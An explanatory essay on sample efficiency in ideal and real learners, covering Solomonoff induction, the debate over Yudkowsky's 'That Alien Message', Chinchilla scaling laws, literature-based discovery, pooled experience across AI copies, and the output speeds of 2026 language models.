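People do worse when they have to combine several pieces of evidence deliberately. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a review from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. He thought they mostly understood each observation correctly but combined them badly. An ideal learner would then be two to five times as sample-efficient as people, far less than a thousand times.

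A later paper, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), complicates this. In its experiment, 500 people received signals of 16 strengths. They reacted too little to the strong signals and too much to the weak ones, and the switch came at signals that are right about 64 percent of the time. They treated the very weakest signals as if they were twice as strong. This is overconfidence, though it might look like fast learning. Someone who counted every flip of the coin twice would believe the odds were 100 to 1 after about 115 flips, when they were really 10 to 1.

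Other tasks allow far larger gains in sample efficiency. Suppose someone has to find a number between one and a million by asking yes-or-no questions. Trying the numbers one at a time takes 500,000 questions on average. Asking each time whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range takes 20, a 25,000-fold gain that comes entirely from choosing better questions. A badly designed series of experiments may waste evidence on this scale, and so may a researcher who collects the right data but never thinks of the hypothesis that would explain them. Nobody knows how much of science is like the guessing game rather than the coin.

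### An ideal learner for every problem

The learner in the coin problem was given two hypotheses, but a learner in the real world has to come up with its own. In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to include practically every hypothesis. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from.

If a computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, a particular program of L bits has a probability of 2^−L of coming up. A program ten bits shorter than another is therefore 1,024 times as likely. This is a precise form of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. To predict the next bit of a sequence, the learner takes every program that has reproduced the sequence so far and averages their predictions, weighted by these probabilities.

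Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives a limit on how wrong such a learner can be. Let M be the probability it gives to the next bit being 1, and μ the true probability. Then

expected total of (M − μ)² over all predictions ≤ K ln 2 / 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the data, or generates the true probabilities if chance is involved. (K depends slightly on the choice of computer.)

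The proof uses the fact that the learner's mixture of programs includes the true one, with a weight of about 2^−K. The mixture therefore gives any run of data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true program gives it. This means the learner's total log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the data, exceeds the true program's by at most K ln 2, however long the sequence is. The 2 in the formula comes from the fact that, for a yes-or-no prediction, the squared error is at most half the expected excess log loss.

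If K is 100 bits, the total squared error is at most about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the learner can make at most about 3,500 such errors in an infinite sequence. Where no chance is involved, the learner makes at most about 1.4 wrong guesses for each bit of the program, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), or about 140 for a 100-bit program. Where chance is involved, even a perfect learner keeps making some wrong guesses. If it knows that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, it will still miss 40 percent of the flips. Attempts to predict people's lives from extensive records may have a similar minimum error rate.

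Nobody can build this learner. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can identify all of them, so no general method can work out the votes. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) adds that no computable predictor can meet the same bound for every computable source. Even a crude search is impractical beyond small programs. A machine that tested a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years to test every 100-bit program.

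Solomonoff's answer was to approximate by finding the programs with the largest total weight in the time available. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that this is in tension with the standard defence of the method. Which programs count as short depends on the choice of computer, and the defence is that learners using different computers will agree once they have enough data. But computable approximations do not always come to agree. Even if they did, agreement in the long run would be of little use to a learner whose whole advantage is that it needs few examples.

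Two puzzles on the forum LessWrong show that the error bound is a poor guide to practical difficulty. In 2022 a member posted a file of 2,095 numbers and asked others to find the short program that had produced it. They solved it within two days. The next puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program of similar length, with only integer arithmetic, logic and arrays, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author would have been shocked if anyone had solved it. K is about the same for both files, so Solomonoff's ideal learner would need about as little data for one as for the other. The second is harder for people because finding its program takes more searching.

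Cryptography offers an extreme case. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a secret key into a long stream of bits. The ideal learner would soon recover the key and predict the rest, but if cryptographers are right about these programs, nobody with a realistic amount of computing can do better than guess. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the information in a set of data depends on the observer. It separates the part that a learner with limited computing can turn into reusable structure, called epiplexity, from the part that will always look random to that learner. More computing can change what falls into each part, so a faster mind may also become more sample-efficient by finding patterns that a slower one has to treat as noise.

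### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that people are very far from the limit of sample efficiency. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a code of bright and dim flashes. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which form a grid. Physicists and cryptographers work on it for years and are left with two main theories, one of which is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space.

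Ten years later a second grid arrives, consistent with those objects having moved slightly. The third shows how the movements change, which forces a large revision of the physics. The fifth looks almost exactly as expected. People discover that the senders are rather dim beings running our universe as a simulation. Before the senders suspect anything, people work out the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' equivalent of the internet, and order the parts for a first generation of tiny machines.

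Yudkowsky argues that not even Einstein came close to using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the leading one. The machine might even guess it from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends. He accepts that there is a limit, since a single bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But he points out that people who hear the word "bounded" imagine a bound of some familiar size, even though something as large as a supernova's power output is also bounded.

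The story gives its humans speed as well as sample efficiency. The period from the first attempts at communication to the end lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, a speed-up of about sixty billion times. The humans get little data, but they have ten years to think about each frame. The story is therefore weaker evidence for sample efficiency alone than it looks. It fits better with the idea that enough thinking can make up for missing data.

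In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a reply. He accepts that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the machine could infer that it was a solid object in three dimensions. But the gains shrink quickly. Once the machine has established that the apple falls with constant acceleration, a twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. More pixels do not guarantee more information either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records nothing about the room.

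The frames also lack the evidence that would point to Newton's theory, let alone Einstein's. Newton held that all masses attract each other, but two apples in a video fall side by side without visibly approaching one another, because the attraction between them is so weak. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than a second apple half a metre away pulls it. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a shield against draughts to measure such a force. A machine that had seen only the video could explain it more simply by supposing that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The correct theory requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

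Einstein's predictions differ from Newton's by even less. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers needed very precise observations over a long period to notice. titotal ends by revealing that the pictures of an apple and of grass he had asked readers to study were both computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

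One defender of the story argued that the apple's fall is no more evidence for Newton's theory than for Einstein's, so the choice depends on which theory is simpler. The defender added that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory for a mind as used to curved geometry as we are to flat. titotal objected that Newton's equation is shorter and much easier to compute. The defender replied that how easily a theory can be simulated doesn't affect how simply it can be stated. titotal then granted that general relativity looks natural to anyone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but said that a machine with only three frames would lack that knowledge.

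Others thought the pictures contained more information than he allowed. Real apples depend on chemistry, which could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, and a photograph can contain millions of bits, far more than it takes to write down the laws of physics. But most of those bits describe the particular apple and camera. A critic also pointed out that the learner has to describe the camera, the planet and the light as well as the laws, and that these extra descriptions may be far longer than the laws. A preference for short descriptions could then favour the wrong physics. Even the defender who had argued for the simplicity of general relativity declined to defend the three-frame claim and said it might be an overstatement.

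### Thinking of a theory and confirming it

Much of this quarrel is about the difference between thinking of a theory and finding it probable. titotal attacks the claim that a superintelligence would find general relativity fairly probable after a frame or two, but Yudkowsky literally wrote only that it would have thought of the theory. titotal recognises that reading but considers it uninteresting, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations too.

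By Bayes' theorem, data changes the odds between two theories only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose that general relativity takes 100 bits more to describe than the theory that things near the ground accelerate downwards. A Solomonoff learner then starts with odds of about 10^30 to 1 against general relativity. Both theories predict the same pixels in a video of a falling apple, so every frame has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a million hours of such video would leave the odds unchanged. General relativity also predicts that starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree), while a Newtonian calculation gives half that. One measurement of 1.75 arcseconds with a standard error of 0.15 would multiply the odds of general relativity against the Newtonian theory by more than 20 million.

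So titotal is right about confirmation, and greater intelligence cannot change that result. Yudkowsky's claim about merely thinking of the theory is close to trivial for an ideal learner, because a Solomonoff learner already includes every computable theory before it sees the first frame, and seeing the apple adds none. For a machine with limited computing power, the claim depends on how many theories it can search and in what order, which neither side could measure.

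Thinking of a theory early is valuable, even without evidence for it. Leibniz objected to Newton's absolute space on grounds that required no new observations. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, four years before astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse, and they probably would not have looked for that exact figure without his prediction. A learner that has the right hypothesis can choose the one observation that will test it, much as the efficient player in the guessing game chooses the right question. This is probably how a learner could make very large gains in sample efficiency, but someone would still have to make the observation.

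### The exceptional learner

Several researchers treat learning as central to intelligence. In 2019 Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from that experience. With the weights and averages left out, his formula is the difficulty of the generalisation divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience.

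Chollet divides because skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. A machine can perform well without working out much for itself if a programmer writes the rules of the task into it or a developer trains it on almost every case it will meet. By his definition, a chess program that knows only chess is not very intelligent, however well it plays. Neither is a learner that picks up a subject in a day because it already knew nearly all of it. The difference might not matter to an employer, but it should matter to a scientist who wants to know how the learner will do in an unfamiliar subject.

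Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares Chollet's definition with five others, including IQ and the pursuit of rewards, and prefers a definition based on predicting the future accurately and being able to benefit from the predictions. Solomonoff's learner would score well on accuracy but get nothing for the ability to benefit, since it only predicts.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, hopes to build a similar machine. He described it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which also covered why people generalise better than models. According to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*, he suggests thinking of a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who can learn any job extremely fast, rather than a mind that already knows everything. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil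 revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that his company had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and might be about to unveil its first product.

A superintelligent fifteen-year-old would start its first day at a hospital with no medical experience. If it needed a thousandth as many patients as a human doctor to become competent, it could get there within days, but it would make beginner's mistakes until then. To learn about conditions that take ten years to develop, it would still have to wait ten years or read other doctors' records. Sutskever's picture therefore describes how quickly the machine improves but leaves open how good it is at any given moment.

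If sample efficiency were all there is to Bostrom's "quality", we would have a unit for measuring it. Sample efficiency does fit some examples of quality, such as a good detective who needs fewer clues or a gifted student who sees the general rule after one worked problem.

The reduction fails for problems where the learner doesn't lack evidence. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind published in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from any human games. It started from the rules and played millions of games against itself. The rules determine which moves are best, so in principle it needed no outside data. Finzi and colleagues use this example against the traditional view that computation cannot create information, and they make the same point about mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms. AlphaZero's sample efficiency was infinite if we count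 human games but poor if we count games against itself, and neither figure measures how well it plays.

The chimpanzee is also a problem for reducing quality to sample efficiency, because no number of triangles would teach it Pythagoras' theorem. Sample efficiency seems to capture the part of quality that involves learning facts about the world from observation. It misses the ability to reason out what those facts imply, and it is no use for comparing two minds on ideas that one of them can never have.

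### Why every fast learner needs a good prior

The proof of Solomonoff's bound also shows that fast learning comes from a prior that gives the true hypothesis a large weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that if this weight is w, the total expected error, suitably measured, is at most ln(1/w). A learner that was certain of the truth from the start makes no avoidable errors. Each time the initial weight halves, the limit rises by only 0.69. If the weight is zero, no amount of evidence will raise it.

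The coin shows the same thing in flips. These are the approximate numbers needed to become 100 to 1 sure of the right answer:

| Starting odds (biased : fair) | If the coin is biased | If the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1,000,000 | 910 | 0 |
| 1 : 1 | 230 | 230 |
| 10 : 1 | 110 | 340 |
| 100 : 1 | 0 | 450 |

A learner can therefore settle the question in a thousandth of 230 flips, which is less than one flip, only if it is already sure of the answer. If it is sure of the wrong answer, it needs about twice as many flips as a learner that starts undecided.

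A learner that favored no pattern over any other would do even worse. Ten flips have 1,024 possible sequences. If the learner treats them all as equally likely, nine heads in a row teach it nothing about the tenth flip, because two sequences remain, one ending in heads and the other in tails. To learn anything from the past, it has to assume in advance that some patterns are more likely than others. Even the learner in the earlier example, who treated every possible bias as equally likely, assumed that the coin had a fixed bias.

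Averaged over every possible world, no learner is better than any other. One learner is faster than another in practice because its prior better suits the world it is in. People get such a prior from evolution, and a language model gets one from its training text. Thinking can also improve a prior by working out what existing knowledge implies for a new case, but it needs some knowledge to start from.

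A large advantage in sample efficiency may also be confined to the subjects that the prior suits. Solomonoff imagined asking his ideal system questions about algebra until it made hardly any errors, then switching without warning to linguistics, where it would start making errors again. His bound allows for this because K is higher for both subjects together, since a program that can answer questions on both is much longer than one that handles only algebra. As a remedy, he suggested building useful concepts into the reference computer beforehand, which would shorten the programs that need them. The system would then need fewer examples to learn linguistics because part of the necessary knowledge would already be built in.

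## The theory of learning from a thousand times more data

A learner whose prior suits a subject badly can still master it with enough examples, and developers give language models far more text than any person could read. According to a LessWrong post that disagrees with the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, leading open models train on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would cover 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, each day, and would need about half a million years to read 30 trillion tokens. That speed is close to the averages in *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), which combined 190 studies and found 238 words a minute for English non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At those speeds, the reading would take between 490,000 and 540,000 years.

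In sixty years this reader would finish about 3.5 billion tokens, so the model has read more than 8,000 times as much. If we count only text, some machines have already learned from thousands of times more data than a person. Much of the extra text is repetitive, since the five-hundredth report of a football match adds little to the first. But some of it is useful, and the easiest benefit to calculate is precision.

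### Faint patterns

If n independent measurements each vary with a standard deviation of σ, their average typically misses the true value by about

σ/√n.

A thousand times more measurements shrink this error by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, so a learner can detect an effect 32 times fainter. The learner needed about 23,000 flips to identify a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. With 23 million flips, the same learner could identify one that lands heads 50.03 percent of the time.

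Suppose a drug raises the risk of a rare complication from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. A comparison of 10,000 patients who take it with 10,000 similar patients who don't has a standard error of about 4.6 cases per 10,000, which is far too large to detect one extra case. With 10 million patients in each group, the standard error falls to 0.14 cases per 10,000, and the effect is about seven times that size. If counts of complications are the only evidence, even an ideal learner couldn't reliably detect the effect from the smaller groups, so greater sample efficiency can't replace the extra data here.

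Extra data adds almost nothing when an effect is strong. If a drug cures nine in ten patients of a disease that otherwise kills everyone, the first twenty patients are enough to show that it works, and the next twenty thousand only make the estimate of its cure rate more precise.

### The scaling law

Language contains both strong and faint patterns, and it is hard to say in advance how much more text should help. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured it. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

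L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the model's average log loss in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the irreducible error, which even an ideal predictor would have, because what people write isn't fully predictable. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. The second term is the extra error from having only N parameters, however well they are set. The third is the extra error from training on only D tokens.

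A thousand times more data divides the third term by 1,000^0.28, or about 7, and leaves the other two unchanged. For Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. With a thousand times the text, the loss would be 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.024 = 1.797, about 7 percent less. The model's uncertainty about the next token would fall from the equivalent of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.0.

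The loss L is an average over all text, so a small drop in it can accompany large gains on rare subjects. If a language makes up one token in 100,000, a model could go from not knowing it to being fluent with hardly any change in L.

Hoffmann and colleagues note that b could in theory be as high as 0.5 for this kind of training, which would shrink the data term by a factor of 32 instead of 7. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the exponent is so low. To use a token 30 places back, a model has to detect the correlation between tokens that far apart. The sampling noise in that correlation falls with the square root of the amount of text, but the correlation weakens with distance. More text therefore lets the model use tokens further back, which improve its predictions less.

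They measured both kinds of decay in a collection of short stories and one of Wikipedia articles. By their formula, 1,000 times more text extends the usable distance 40 to 50 times but divides the avoidable error by only about 2.7 to 3.6. The exponents they predicted, 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, were consistent with those of models they trained on each collection. Their tests reached back only a few tens of tokens, so it is unclear whether the explanation holds for models that read whole books at once.

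The 2022 constants also needed correcting, because the program that fitted them had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They could tell something was wrong because the original paper's margin of uncertainty for one exponent was about 50 times narrower than theirs. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a margin that narrow would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, around 600,000 in all, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

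| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Shrinkage of the data term with 1,000 times the data | 7-fold | 12.5-fold |
| Most data that extra parameters can save | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the 2022 advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter held up under changes to the analysis behind it.

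### How far a bigger model can replace data

The last row of the table shows how much less text a developer would need to reach the same loss if its model could have unlimited parameters.

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model with 1 percent more parameters has to make do with about 1 percent less text. At the best split, the gain from the one just cancels the loss from the other, which means that

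a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The parameter term is then b/a times the data term, and the total error above E is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let N grow without limit, so that the parameter term vanishes. A smaller amount of text, D′, gives the same loss as before if its data term alone equals that total:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, and therefore D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the 2022 constants, this factor is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives it as "a factor of ~10". He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than these models, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The corrected constants lower the factor to 7.1, which slightly strengthens his case.

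Patel's argument starts from a model with the best split between parameters and data, but many models don't have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train some models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. More of such a model's error comes from its size. If it was trained on ten times the text that suits its size, the 2022 constants imply that a model with unlimited parameters could match it with 29 times less data. For a model trained on a hundred times the text that suits its size, the factor is 140. Most of the text saved was only making up for the model being small. Patel's factor is too low for these models, though 140 is still well short of thousands.

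An infinitely large model is also far outside the range of any experiment. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the 2022 formula is off by several percent when model size and data are most out of proportion. They get better predictions by raising the sum of the last two terms to a fitted power. The derivation above still works because the same loss requires the same sum. The constants from their two full sets of training runs give limits of 2.7-fold and 7.7-fold. So, in several fits, increasing model size from a balanced start can replace a good part of the data but nowhere near all of it.

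By the same reasoning, a model about ten times smaller could reach the same loss if it were trained on unlimited text.

No amount of text lowers E, so the value of further data depends on how close models already are to it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, for predictions from short passages, and finds that the best model it measured reached 0.638, less than 8 percent above that floor. But no model has reached the floor, and estimates of it depend heavily on the formula. On one set of training runs, the 2022 formula puts E at 0.45 and the version that Videau and colleagues prefer puts it at 0.03. They argue that none of the runs was large enough to show where the loss levels off, and they don't believe that the true floor is almost zero.

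### Undiscovered public knowledge

The loss measures how well a model predicts the kind of text people have written, but part of the value of reading everything is reaching conclusions that nobody has written down.

In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for published findings that together imply something nobody has noticed. His first example, from 1986, concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers constrict. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud patients. Neither citations nor other bibliographic clues linked the two groups. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* explains,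 Raynaud patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily, and fish oil contains an acid that reduces both problems, so it might help them.

Swanson later reported that a controlled trial with 32 patients at Albany Medical College supported the idea. The investigators concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasms. Swanson, who was not a physician, also used similar methods to find a neglected link between magnesium and migraine, which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists among his results.

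Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something useful that neither reveals alone. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of literatures. A scholar who knows ten literatures can compare 45 pairs, while a system that knows 10,000 can compare about 50 million. With a thousand times more data, the system therefore has about a million times more pairs to search, a far larger gain than the improvement the scaling law predicts from the same increase in data.

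Nearly all of those extra pairs lead to no discovery. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the fish oil discovery using word-frequency statistics, but they knew what they were looking for. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly connected with Raynaud's disease, ranked by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more refined measure moved it down to 1,512th. Swanson hadn't searched in this open-ended way, so the ranking doesn't discredit his method. But a clinic working down the first list at ten trials a year would have taken about a century to reach fish oil. To benefit from the extra pairs, a system also needs to understand blood and blood vessels well enough to pick out the few that deserve a trial.

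### A thousand years of practice in one

Training data can come from an AI system's own work as well as from existing text. Copies of one system can each practise a job for a year, and because they share the same parameters, a developer can train one set of parameters on all their records and load the result onto every machine. If there were a thousand copies, each would then have the benefit of a thousand years of practice. People can't pool their experience this way. A surgeon can describe an operation to a colleague, but the description doesn't convey most of the skill.

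Machines that play games or drive cars already learn from pooled experience. The LessWrong post estimates that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, played 13,300 years' worth of games against versions of itself in 44 days. The post also reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for sixty years covers 780,000 miles, so Tesla's total equals nearly 13,000 lifetimes of driving. Patel points out that a developer can spread the cost of what a model learns over billions of later sessions. It can therefore afford a training process that would be far too wasteful for one person.

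Pooling helps most with rare events. Suppose a doctor sees 2,000 new patients a year and a disease affects one in 100,000 of them. The doctor will see a case about once in fifty years, but a thousand copies of the doctor that share their records will see twenty a year. If a disease takes ten years to develop, the copies will still have to wait ten years to observe how it develops.

How often the copies share what they learn also matters. If they share every night, each begins the second day with a thousand days of experience and can practise something harder. Waiting until the end of the first year would give them a thousand beginners' years to pool, full of the same mistakes, with nothing from a learner who has ten years of experience.

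Copies also tend to be wrong together. If the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, the average of n copies is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand copies count as 91, and even a million would count as slightly fewer than 100. Varied work in varied places keeps ρ low, so a thousand cars in a thousand towns will probably learn more than a thousand cars in one.

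### Bias and missing experiments

The square-root law applies to random errors, which tend to cancel. A bias pushes every measurement the same way, and the typical error of an average is then

√(bias² + σ²/n).

More data reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a biased sample. In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, collected about 2.4 million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. For a random sample of that size, the standard error would be about 0.03 percentage points. Roosevelt won, and the magazine's figure for him was nearly 20 points too low, because the people who received and returned its ballots were not typical voters. A thousand times as many ballots from the same sort of people would have made the estimate more precise but just as wrong. George Gallup correctly predicted Roosevelt's win with a sample of about 50,000.

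Even accurate records may lack the comparison needed to tell whether a drug is harmful. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients die more often than others. The drug may be harmful, or the patients may already have been dying. If both explanations predict exactly the same records, even ten million records leave the odds unchanged, just as the video of the apple can't distinguish between theories of gravity that predict the same video. A trial that assigns the drug by coin toss breaks the link between the treatment and how ill the patient was, so a thousand patients could be enough to settle the question.

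Majumdar (2026) proves a related limit for language models in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. If the input lacks information on which the answer depends, more training data, parameters or computing cannot recover it. He divides the resulting uncertainty into a part that further context could remove and a part that nothing could remove, because the question is a matter of taste and has no fixed answer. Uncertainty in medical diagnosis is of the first kind, since another test can help. A model trained on every medical journal could learn the usual test results in such cases, but not the results for a patient nobody has tested.

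More records can be more useful if they are also more varied. One hospital in ten thousand may have run out of the drug for a month and treated its sickest patients without it. A person who knew a few hospitals would probably never hear of that month, but a system that had read the records of all of them could find it and compare those patients with equally sick patients who got the drug. The comparison would be reliable only if nothing else at the hospital had changed at the same time.

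## How fast deployed AI systems think and work

To calculate how many times faster than a person a machine thinks, we need a speed for the person. The best-known estimate comes from two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the output of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

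*The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, by Neith, describes how researchers estimated the speed of human thought without running experiments of their own. They searched studies, popular articles and Guinness World Records for activities that people had been timed doing. For each one, they estimated how many different things the person could have done in the time, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is random letters, so their fingers can't be the only limit.

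| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to a talk in English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
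| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figure of a billion bits a second comes from the eye. Each eye has about six million cones, a type of light-sensitive cell in the retina, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person, and nobody has explained why the whole person transmits no more than that.

Some critics think the brain must take in far more than this unconsciously. In reply, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The wiring of their visual cortex changed to match, but learning that lines fall within 40 degrees of a possible 180 takes only about two bits. Meister told Neith that faster unconscious learning is possible in principle, but that he knows of no proven case. Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at the same university, suspects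 that existing experiments don't show everything the brain can do, and wants studies of much harder tasks at which people become extraordinarily good. The estimates also vary tenfold, so the figure of 10 is only approximate.

A bigger problem for our purpose is that the figure measures behaviour rather than thought. Ten bits a second is roughly how fast people can turn thoughts into choices. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but that doesn't mean the player is thinking slowly. We can infer little from a person's output speed about how much work goes into each choice, and the same is true of a machine's.

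### Tokens per second

In autumn 2026, the leading language models wrote somewhat less than 100 tokens a second in ordinary service. In its *LLM Leaderboard*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 79 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 83 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each at its highest-scoring setting. Models had become much better since the start of the year, but not much faster. In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gave 65 tokens a second for the best coding models of both Anthropic and OpenAI in February.

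Companies also sell faster service. Once a chip has fetched a model's parameters from memory, it can use them for many customers at once. This saves money but slows each customer's answer. Goedecke thinks Anthropic's "fast mode" serves fewer customers at once, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. Fast mode launched in February at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for six times the price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers the same speedup for double the price. The model itself doesn't change, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*.

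Special hardware can run models much faster. The programmer Simon Willison recorded two examples from February 2026 in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which generated 1,000 tokens a second, and raised its speed to 1,200 within nine days. Taalas, a Canadian company, demonstrated a chip built for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, that generated 17,000 tokens a second, fast enough to produce a 100,000-word novel in about eight seconds.

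Faster models tend to be less capable. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Taalas stored its parameters at low precision to fit them on the chip. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and Goedecke found that it got confused and misused its tools in ways the full model never would. Artificial Analysis found the same pattern across the market. On its index, a weighted combination of test scores, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 234 tokens a second and scored 36, while K2 Horizon wrote 681 and scored 18.

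Goedecke thinks six times the speed is not worth 20 percent more mistakes, because users spend most of their time dealing with mistakes rather than waiting. But waiting time would fall by five-sixths and fixing time would grow by a fifth, so the user would lose time overall only if fixing already took more than about four times as long as waiting. That may well be true for a programmer on a difficult project, but it is less likely for someone who wants a quick summary.

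By August 2026, a highly capable model could also be fast. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, could write up to 750 tokens a second for selected customers, as much as 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras (2026), which makes the chips, reported that the fast service used the same parameters, precision and reasoning settings as the standard one. Each chip is an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside its processors. It can read all of that memory in about two millionths of a second, which largely removes the delay in fetching parameters that limits ordinary chips. The model is too big for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next.

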